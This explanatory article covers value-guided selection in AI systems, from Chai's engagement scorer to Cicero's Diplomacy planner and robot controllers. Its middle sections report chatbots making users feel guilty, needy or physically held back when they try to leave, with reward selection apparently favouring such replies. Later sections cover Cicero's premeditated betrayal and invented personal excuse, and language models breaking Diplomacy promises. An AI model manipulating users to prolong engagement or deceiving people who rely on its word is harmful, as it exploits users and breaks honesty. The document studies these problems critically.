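Irvine and colleagues did not ask people to judge which replies were engaging. They took the labels from the app's logs, using a number K:

- label 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply;
- label 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user leaves after the chatbot's tenth reply. With K = 1, only the tenth reply gets a 0. With K = 2, the ninth does too, because the user sent just one message after it. The scorer learns from millions of such examples to estimate the probability that the user will send at least K more messages, given the conversation and the draft.

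In reinforcement learning terms, the scorer is a value estimator for a reward of 1 that arrives with the Kth further user message, so K is its horizon. This horizon is a hard cutoff, unlike a discount factor, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. With K = 2, a conversation that continues for two more user messages gets the same label as one that continues for two hundred.

The choice of K can change which draft wins. Suppose 95% of users answer a cliffhanger, and 80% of those send a second message. A plainer reply gets an answer from 90%, and 95% of those send a second message. The cliffhanger wins with K = 1, 0.95 to 0.90, but the plainer reply wins with K = 2, about 0.86 to 0.76.

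A larger K also makes the labels noisier. If a user stops because dinner is ready, K = 8 labels the last eight replies as failures. In Chai's trials, K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and raising K to 4 or 8 brought no further gain. The published draft of the paper still has "X%" in place of the size of the gain. Chai later described the effect of tuning K as marginal. So this slow layer has a horizon of only about two user messages and, like Kuaishou's RLUR, acts as often as the fast one.

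### Trials with Chai's users

The dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, so a full conversation appeared once for each reply. Each record also included any star rating and whether the user asked for a new version of the reply, which Chai calls a retry.

To test a scorer, the researchers randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without it, then compared conversation lengths over at least twelve hours and 20,000 sessions. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% with 24 million examples. About 14 points of that gain came from changing how much of the conversation the scorer could read. Making the scorer ten times larger added only 5 points.

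The scorer also worked with a drafting model it had not been built for. Pygmalion, another version of GPT-J, produced conversations 16% longer than Chai's own version when neither had a scorer. Adding the scorer to Pygmalion raised the gain to 54%.

Choosing among 8 drafts instead of 4 also lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and choosing among 16 instead of 4 lengthened them by 13.6%. But Chai kept using 4. Each doubling of the number of drafts doubled the cost of producing a reply, and one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

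Irvine and colleagues ran a longer trial to measure retention, following four groups of new users for 30 days. One group's chatbot had no scorer, and the other groups' chatbots had scorers trained on different labels. They report a minimum of 10,000 users per group for their retention tests. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a scorer.

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
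|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The scorer that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, conversation length is a hackable proxy for retention, because switching from the second scorer to the first lengthens conversations but lowers retention. The retention gap between those two groups is about twice its combined margin of error, so the drop in retention is likely but not certain.

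The group with the 30% gain in retention had conversations only 16.8% longer, which also qualifies the paper's headline claim that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70% and that this translates into a retention gain of more than 30%. Combining the best result from more data with the best result from more drafts would give a gain in length of roughly 70% (1.51 × 1.136 ≈ 1.71), but the retention trial tested no such system.

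Both gains are relative. If 10% of new users would otherwise have remained on day 30, a 30% gain means that 13% did. The baseline was an unfiltered chatbot, whereas Kuaishou measured its much smaller gains against a ranking system that engineers had tuned for years.

The researchers also excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from the average conversation length, for the sound statistical reason that a few very long ones would otherwise dominate it. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations ended within 10 messages, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. The average therefore provides no information about the people who talk to the app most, for whom longer conversations are most likely to be a problem.

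### The arithmetic of selection

The scorer can't write anything, so its influence depends on what the drafts contain. Suppose, as in the earlier chatbot example, that one draft in ten is bad, here because it tries to make the user feel guilty about leaving, and that the scorer always prefers such a draft. With four independent drafts, the app sends a guilt-inducing reply 34% of the time, although the drafting model still produces one only 10% of the time. An ordinary reply gets through only if every draft is ordinary. So if a share p of drafts has some feature that the scorer always prefers, the share of sent replies with that feature is

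1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A weaker preference has a smaller effect. The last column of the table is for a scorer that is three times as likely to pick a guilt-inducing draft as any one ordinary draft beside it.

| Drafts (N) | Scorer always prefers guilt | Scorer is three times as likely to pick it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 8 | 57% | 21% |
| 16 | 81% | 23% |

If the scorer consistently prefers guilt-inducing drafts, their share of the replies sent keeps rising as the app generates more drafts, whereas with the weaker preference it levels off at 25%. Selection can also suppress a behaviour. If the scorer always ranked guilt-inducing drafts last, the app would send one only when all four drafts were guilt-inducing, which would happen once in 10,000 replies.

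Best-of-N selection can make any kind of reply at most N times as common as it is among the drafts, while soft reweighting has no such built-in limit. If one draft in a hundred induces guilt, choosing among four drafts raises the share of guilt-inducing replies to at most 3.9%.

Chai's labels may favour such replies when a user says goodbye. If the chatbot answers politely and the user leaves, the reply gets a 0. If it answers with a reproach and the user writes back to protest, the reply gets a 1 when K = 1. When K = 2, the user has to write back twice. The label doesn't distinguish a user who is enjoying the conversation from one who is trying to end it.

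### Farewells in six companion apps

In 2025, marketing researchers audited how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before sending a farewell, such as a remark that it was about to log off. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two people independently checked all 1,200 for six manipulative tactics.

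| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The audit's main figure, 37%, is the average for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also claimed they would suffer, pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something interesting still to come, role-played physically holding the user back, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

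Two of these apps have since run into trouble for other reasons. Apple removed Talkie from its App Store over sexual content, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), and Character.AI went bankrupt, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026).

The same researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange of this kind from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

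| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

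All five tactics kept people talking for longer, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Judging by participants' ratings of their own feelings, they seem to have kept talking out of curiosity after the hint and out of anger after most of the tactics. Guilt didn't explain the effect either, even for replies apparently meant to cause it, though people may need to know a chatbot for more than 15 minutes before it can make them feel guilty. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. In 75% the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. Each of those messages would count as engagement under Chai's rule with K = 1.

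A scorer that looks only one or two messages ahead would tend to score all five tactics highly. The ratings in the last column suggest that a scorer predicting whether people will still use the app in a month would tend to give restraint and neediness lower scores, if people act on their stated intentions. The same ratings give no reason to expect a lower score for the hint, which prolonged conversations most and did not make people want to quit. In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

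### Whether selection caused the tactics

The audit does not show that reward-based selection caused these replies, because it recorded only what each app sent and had no access to the rejected drafts or the scores. Other causes are plausible. Language models learn from fiction, which often includes clingy lovers and dramatic goodbyes, and Chai fine-tuned its 2023 model on novels. Users write many of the characters, and some presumably want a possessive companion. A developer may also have told the chatbot to keep people talking. The researchers leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, instructions or fine-tuning.

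Comparing the apps reveals little about whether selection for longer conversations leads to manipulation. Chai's selection is the best documented, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that showed any manipulation. That counts against the idea that such selection is enough to produce a high rate, but the apps also differ in their models, characters and safety rules. The researchers also collected Chai's replies through its programming interface, which may not apply the same selection as the app.

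The rate of manipulation among sent replies tells us little about the scorer. If Chai was still choosing among four drafts, the audit's rate of 13.5% is consistent with three different scorers. A scorer that always ranked manipulative drafts first would produce that rate if 3.6% of drafts were manipulative. One that ignored manipulation would produce it if 13.5% were, and one that always ranked manipulative drafts last would produce it if 61% were.

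To test whether selection favours manipulation, a company could save all four drafts for a large number of farewells and have people label which are manipulative, without knowing which one the app sent. If it does, manipulative messages should make up a larger share of sent replies than of drafts, and their share of sent replies should grow as the number of drafts rises. Switching the scorer off for a random group of users would show whether the tactics become rarer without it. Retraining the scorer on labels that ignore everything after a farewell would show whether the reward was responsible.

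Outsiders could run part of this test on the 2023 system, because Irvine and colleagues released models, code and anonymised conversations. That would show what the old scorer rates highly, but the companies have since changed their methods.

### From selecting replies to training on them

Chai's later publications describe the same goals. *Applied Research* lists best-of-N selection alongside methods that train the language model itself, and says that engagement and monetisation improve when Chai's AI does. *AI Post Training* reports using ten times more computing power for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It names the algorithms but not the reward, though the same page lists a talk by a Chai researcher about optimising for user retention. Chai (2026) says in a press release that it is combining this work with safety guardrails.

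Best-of-4 selection can only shift the replies of a fixed drafting model so far, but training the model on the selected replies removes that limit. Suppose the company trains the model to imitate the selected replies exactly, then selects among its new drafts and repeats the process. If the scorer always prefers guilt-inducing replies, their share rises from 10% to 34% in the first round, 81% in the second and 99.9% in the third. Real training is less extreme because companies mix in other data and update their scorers. But Irvine and colleagues had already planned a similar cycle, in which they would alternate between retraining the chatbot and the scorer on the latest conversations.

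Meta has built such a cycle for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The stated goal is to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use the characters. For each new version, Meta generates several replies to recent user messages, keeps the highest-scoring ones as training examples, and then applies reinforcement learning. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

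Nie and colleagues get their main reward from paid annotators, who compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. They also trained a model to predict whether the user would write back within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label with K = 1. They decided that predictors of user behaviour were too easy to exploit as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. They use the predictors of continuing and of thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies for the training examples, so these predictors still influence the fast layer, but less than a direct reward would.

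Training for the twelfth version pushed too hard on the reward model. On messages from users, the reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's 71% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the live test, use fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats any preference rate above 65% as a warning.

Engagement fell in the live test, which showed that that estimate was wrong. A manipulative farewell that keeps people talking would pass the same test, because the fault would be in the reward rather than the estimate. Nie and colleagues also track features of the replies, such as refusals, preachy language, emoji use and obedience to instructions, but none of the main measures they list covers pressure on a user who wants to leave.

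## Cicero: a planner that tells a dialogue model what to intend

Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, has a slow planner that works out which moves would serve it best. A language model then writes messages to fit those moves. The planner therefore acts before the writing starts, whereas a companion app's scorer can only choose among replies that a language model has already written.

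In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously. Units of equal strength block each other, so players need support from allies to advance, but no agreement is binding. A player who gains 18 centres wins outright. In Cicero's games, if nobody had won after eight game years, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centres, so ten centres earned four times as much as five.

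Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe the system in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). The fast layer is a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained to imitate messages from about 40,000 online games between people. The slow layer is the planner, whose value function predicts each player's final score. It is slow only in that its estimates extend to the end of the game, since it reruns whenever Cicero sends or receives a message.

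### Predicting everyone's moves

The planner starts with a model of human play, which uses the board, the recent moves and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. These probabilities are the player's anchor policy, τ.

Imitation alone would make Cicero easy to manipulate. In an example from Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), an opponent writes that they are glad Cicero agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so an agent that only imitates might leave Paris even when doing so is a blunder.

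An algorithm called piKL corrects the predictions by assuming that people also want to do well. It applies the reweighting formula introduced earlier to each player i, with the anchor policy as the starting point and λ in place of β:

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a)·exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ)

Here Qᵢ(a) is the player's expected score from action a. Because each player's best action depends on what the others do, piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

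Suppose England has agreed to retreat, and the anchor policy gives retreating a probability of 80% and attacking 20%. If attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.05, piKL predicts an attack with probability 29% at λ = 0.1 and 97% at λ = 0.01. Small values of λ represent players who do whatever scores best, and large ones represent players who act as the conversation suggests. Cicero doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces, so it draws λ from a range of values.

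Conversations are private, so Cicero runs this calculation separately with each opponent. It then combines the six predictions and chooses its own action a to maximise

u(a) + 0.003·ln τ(a)

The first term is Cicero's expected score, on a scale where the seven players' scores add up to 1. The second term favours actions that a person would probably take after the same conversation. It has a small weight, so Cicero is much freer to choose other actions than its opponents usually are in its predictions.

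The value function behind u was trained through self-play, in which copies of the agent play each other. The copies played without messages because simulating their conversations would have taken too much computation. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the copies' play close to recorded human moves, which already reflect the deals people make. The value function takes in the board and recent orders but no dialogue, so it gives the same value to two positions that differ only in what Cicero has promised.

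### From a plan to a message

The planner passes the dialogue model an intent, which is a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero's part for the current turn is the action it currently plans to take. For the recipient, the planner picks the action that would help Cicero most among those that are reasonably likely both under piKL and in a conversation between people. If the intent has Austria supporting Cicero's move into Bulgaria, the dialogue model might write a request for that support.

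To learn this skill, the dialogue model needed human messages labelled with the plans behind them. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to infer orders from conversations, rather than using players' final orders as labels, because people lie and change their minds. They first removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judging by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow.

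Diplomacy experts checked unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that used the board but no intents.

Several filters then remove faulty messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and another filter removes a message if it lowers the probability that the model of human play assigns to Cicero's intended action. In a test on about 1,000 messages, this last filter caught 65% of those that contradicted the intent.

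A third check, the value-based filter, screens out messages likely to hurt Cicero's own prospects. If Cicero plans to attack England, for example, an honest message about the plan would help England defend itself. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter predicts how the recipient would act after reading it, then calculates the expected score of Cicero's intended action against that response. If the scores differ enough, which the designers expected about 15% of the time, the system discards the three lowest-scoring messages and picks one of the other five at random.

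This selects less strongly than best-of-N with eight candidates, because it can make a given kind of message at most 1.6 times as common, while best-of-N can make it up to eight times as common. However, the two main filters combined do not ensure honesty. When Cicero plans an attack, the consistency filter tends to remove false reassurances and the value filter tends to remove truthful warnings. Small talk and questions about other players can pass both filters and leave the victim unprepared.

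### Results in the league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the players did not know that a particular opponent was an AI. No message during the games showed that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. The results show that the whole system plays well against people, but not how much the messages contributed, because Cicero negotiated in every game.

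### The dispute over honesty

Cicero's designers had a practical reason to favour honesty. Lying is useful in casual games, but strong players rely on alliances that allow more complex long-term strategies, according to Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie*. Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Mike Lewis, one of the designers, wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind..." (quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*).

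In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and reached the opposite conclusion. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero planned the betrayal before making its promise to England.

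The order of the messages is strong evidence against a single, innocent change of plan, but it doesn't establish that the planner devised the lie. Cicero replans after every message, so the plan may have changed more than once. The dialogue model may also have contradicted the plan without the filter catching it. In addition, the promise was conditional, and an intent, which is a list of orders, can't express what Cicero would do if someone else invaded. A record of the intent behind each message would help separate these explanations, but the transcripts contain only the messages.

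Promises about later turns were even less connected to the planner. To save time, Cicero used the model of human play to fill in the later turns of each intent. An offer of lasting peace could therefore reflect what people usually say in that position rather than a long-term plan. This may explain another of Park and colleagues' examples, in which Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

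In another case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The planner probably had nothing to do with the excuse, because intents contain only moves. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life because players often discuss theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such errors.

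Part of the dispute is about the meaning of deception. Lewis's defence depends on what Cicero planned when it wrote a message. Park and colleagues count as deception any regular pattern of creating false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that every message in the North Sea case could have matched Cicero's plan at the time. It still considers the behaviour deceptive, because a person who honestly changes their mind would normally tell the people relying on them.

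### How little a promise weighed

The formula for Cicero's own action has no term for keeping promises, but a promise can still influence the planner by making the promised action more likely under τ, because people often do what they said they would. If the conversation makes keeping the promise 20 times as likely as breaking it, the formula favors keeping it by 0.003·ln 20, or about 0.009. Even a ratio of 1,000 raises this to only 0.021, compared with the average player's score of 0.143.

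Suppose Cicero, playing France, estimates a score of 0.200 for staying out of the English Channel and 0.195 for attacking there. It plans to stay out and truthfully tells England so. Germany then offers to support an attack, which raises the value of attacking to 0.220. With the bonus of 0.009, staying out is worth 0.209, so Cicero attacks. If Germany's offer had raised the value of attacking only to 0.205, Cicero would still have stayed out.

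In this example, every message is honest when Cicero writes it, but England still loses its fleet. Conditioning a message on the current plan prevents the dialogue model from promising something outside that plan, but the planner can still choose a different plan a minute later. At the end of the turn, Cicero plays its most recent plan, even if its messages described an earlier one.

Cicero could still warn England after the change, but the value filter makes that less likely because the warning would reduce the value of the attack. The planner's estimate also largely omits any later harm to Cicero from the betrayal. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the course of a game.

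The fault lies in the planner's objective, so a more accurate forecast of the final score would not reliably fix it. A forecast that included lost trust would discourage some betrayals, but not one that raises the planner's score on the last turn, when there is no later cooperation to lose. It would be more direct to record promises and either forbid the planner from breaking them or penalize it by a fixed amount when it does. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a study of simpler Diplomacy agents, takes the first approach by having its agents negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. Ordinary Diplomacy has no such contracts, so an agent that always kept its word would be easy to exploit unless its promises lapsed when the other side broke theirs.

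### Twenty-four games with people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word. The study ran 24 games with 69 human participants. Each game had two to four humans, and Cicero played the remaining seats. The games produced 27,665 messages. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these participants knew they would face an AI.

Before each negotiation, the researchers recorded every player's planned moves. A language parser then extracted proposed and promised moves from the messages, and the researchers compared these with the final orders. They counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move but did not make it, and successful persuasion when a player made a move that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan.

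| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, but it also sent about twice as many messages per player. Counted per player instead, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and humans broke about 1.4, which is hardly a difference.

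The detector was also unreliable. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones in the test sample. It could not detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had promised a specific move, and it looked back only one message, so it would miss many betrayals of the kind Park and colleagues describe. The study is evidence against the idea that Cicero constantly broke specific promises, but it doesn't show that Cicero was a trustworthy ally.

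Participants trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, because people spotted only five lies in 2,276 messages from other humans. Participants admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to humans.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. To find out whether Cicero's messages mattered, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could communicate and four could not. Depending on the game, the three could send ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

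Messages about moves, the most useful form of communication, added only 0.2 supply centres on average (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's strength therefore seems to come mainly from the planner. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calling what Cicero says over a game "garbage".

This result weakens Park and colleagues' claim that deception helped Cicero win, but it doesn't refute it. The copies of Cicero were harder to persuade than people, so a lie that fails against a copy might work on a person. Testing the claim properly would require games against people in which Cicero sometimes could not send messages.

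### Diplomacy agents since 2025

Newer agents can play Diplomacy without Cicero's elaborate planner. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose moves and outperforms Cicero using 1.5% of the data Cicero was trained on. Planning still influences the model's moves indirectly, because it learns from examples that other programs produced by searching for good moves. The paper addresses the quality of moves but not the problem of promises.

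In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) let ordinary language models play the full game without special training. The same model writes the messages and chooses the orders, with no separate value function. To measure reliability, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify promises and check them against the next set of orders. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

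These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, but they do show that removing the separate planner doesn't make promises reliable. A model that writes a promise in one step and chooses its orders in a later one can still break the promise.

The four models tested broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most. The models may also have broken support promises by mistake, since support orders are hard to write correctly and the models often got them wrong, while staying neutral requires no special order.

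Another of their experiments suggests that negotiation can restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi K2 when players could not send messages, but only 0.65 points higher when they could. The researchers suspect that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies, but they did not test this explanation directly.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that human players who discussed moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more supply centres in the same year. The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.24, and may arise partly because players in strong positions have more to negotiate about.

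A value estimate can also protect the person receiving a message. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value model to detect proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Cicero itself used the same kind of estimate to help decide what to tell other players and when to abandon a plan those players were relying on.

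## Robots whose fast movements are checked or chosen by a value estimate

A robot that runs at three metres per second or pours water has to adjust its movements many times a second, while Cicero has minutes to negotiate each turn. The robot's fast layer therefore has little time to look ahead, and researchers have used value estimates in different ways to make up for this. Agile But Safe switches a running robot to a recovery policy when a collision looks likely. Hume generates several candidate movements and carries out the one with the highest estimated value. π*0.6 uses its value estimate only in training, to label past actions as better or worse.

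Of the three, Agile But Safe comes closest to strict hierarchical reinforcement learning, because it uses a value estimate to switch between two complete policies.

### Agile But Safe: when to stop running freely

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used simulation to train a running policy for the Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. The policy had to reach a goal a few metres away within seven to nine seconds. It earned reward for arriving and for running fast, and lost 100 points for a collision. It learned to avoid most obstacles but still crashed fairly often on crowded courses.

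The slow layer is a reach-avoid value, which predicts whether the running policy will reach its target without a collision. It depends on two functions of the robot's state s. The function l(s) is zero or negative when the robot is within half a metre of the target, and positive elsewhere. The function ζ(s) is positive during a collision and negative otherwise. If s′ is the next state under the running policy, the value is

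V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

Lower values are better, and V(s) is zero or less only if the robot will reach the target without a collision. The values in earlier sections are sums of rewards, but this one uses a minimum and a maximum. The minimum measures how close the robot gets to the target, and the maximum overrides it if the robot collides with something on the way, so fast progress can't make up for a collision.

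Suppose a robot passes through three states, at 2 metres, 1 metre and 0.4 metres from the target. The formula for l gives 0.88, 0.6 and −0.22 for these states, and ζ is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise. If the robot hits nothing, the last state has a value of −0.22, which the equation carries back to the first two. If it hits something at the 1-metre mark, that state has a value of 1 and the first state has a value of 0.88. A robot that stops safely at 1 metre and never reaches the target also gets a positive value, 0.6, so a positive value can mean either a crash or a failure to arrive.

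The researchers trained a network to estimate this value from 200,000 simulated runs. Its inputs are the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays. Another network estimates those distances from a depth camera. Training needs a discount factor to be stable, so they used one of 0.999999. By the usual rule of thumb, that gives a horizon of a million steps, far longer than any run.

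The switching rule has a small safety margin:

- if the estimated value is below −0.05, the running policy controls the robot;
- otherwise, the recovery policy takes over.

The recovery policy has no information about obstacles and only follows commands for forward, sideways and turning speed as quickly as it can. The system searches velocities with an estimated value below −0.05 and commands the one that would bring the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds. The value describes what would happen under the running policy, so the chosen velocity is one at which that policy could safely take control again. The same estimate also determines when to interrupt the running policy.

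The simulated tests used eight obstacles in an area less than half the size of the training area. The table gives averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes.

| System | Success | Collision | Out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Running policy trained with half the speed reward | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
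| Single policy trained with a limit on collisions | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Agile But Safe | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

The switch cut collisions by 16 percentage points, but success rose by less than two points, which is within the variation between training runs. Nearly all the avoided crashes became runs that ended before the robot reached its goal, which is usually better than a crash. The policy trained with half the speed reward ran at about the same speed as Agile But Safe but crashed almost three times as often, so slowing down doesn't explain the drop in collisions.

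On the real robot, the full system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a hall with furniture and an outdoor playground. It reached a top speed of 3.1 metres per second.

### Hume: choosing among candidate movements

*Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its slow system selects a movement using best-of-N selection, and a small, fast controller refines that movement.

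On a humanoid robot, the slow system runs four times a second. Each time, it generates five candidate sequences of 30 actions, and a value head, an extra output network attached to the model, scores them. The highest-scoring sequence goes to the fast controller, which refines 15 actions at a time using the latest camera images. The controller runs six times a second, so the robot receives 90 actions per second. Each candidate covers only a third of a second, but its score estimates how well the rest of the task will go.

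The slow system generates candidate movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It stops at a different stage for each candidate, which makes them more varied, and the fast controller removes the remaining noise.

Song and colleagues trained the value head on recorded demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for the last three steps of each demonstration and 0 for all others. Demonstrations contain few bad actions, so an estimator trained on them can easily overestimate the value of actions that aren't in the data. To counter this, the researchers used calibrated Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions the policy proposes and raises those for actions in the data, but stops lowering an estimate once it falls below the value of a reference policy.

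They then tested two versions of Hume without value-guided selection. One generated a single candidate, and the other picked at random from the usual five. The first two columns give success rates in simulation, and the last gives the average loss on real robots.

| Version | LIBERO household tasks | SimplerEnv tasks with a WidowX arm | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value of five | 98.6% | 72.6% | – |
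| Single candidate | 93.8% | 65.6% | −37 points |
| Random choice from five | 84.9% | 56.3% | −78 points |

Comparing selection with a single candidate is fairer than comparing it with a random choice, which often picks a sequence that is still very noisy. On LIBERO, selection reduced the failure rate from 6.2% to 1.4%. The 37-point loss on real robots probably overstates what selection would add to an ordinary model. Full Hume beat π₀, a leading model without such selection, by only 12.9 points in real-world tests, so Hume without selection would apparently do much worse than π₀. Some of selection's benefit therefore comes from repairing weaknesses in the rest of Hume's design.

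The researchers also report, with examples, that Hume recovers from mistakes such as a missed grasp more often than other models, because one of its candidate actions may correct the mistake. They list the quality of these candidates as a limitation. *RL²-VLA* (2026) points out that extra samples from one model may be "diverse variants of the same failure mode", so its system adds variety to the candidates, but only when the robot appears to be failing.

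Selection also matters more just before a grasp or a placement, when the candidate actions differ and a small difference can decide the outcome, than while the arm moves through free space, when they are nearly the same. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a scorer that estimates how much more common an action is in successful attempts than in failed ones. The training gives more weight to moments when the candidates differ. In simulation and on a real arm, the method raised success rates by up to 13.6 percentage points over using a single sample, and by up to 3.4 points over the best rival method.

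*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) added a value estimate to a planner that searches through possible sequences of actions. Across five sets of LIBERO tasks, at the default search budget, the planner did no better overall than it did without the estimate. In many of the hard failures, the estimated values of the options were too similar to guide the search.

### π*0.6: labelling experience

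The American company Physical Intelligence used the value estimate during training rather than during operation. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that uses a method called RECAP to learn from its own attempts at tasks such as folding laundry.

The reward is the same for every task:

- −1 for each step before the last;
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeds;
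- a large penalty for the last step if it fails.

There is no discounting, so in an attempt that is sure to succeed, the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. A separate network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is then

A = −N + V(state after N steps) − V(state now)

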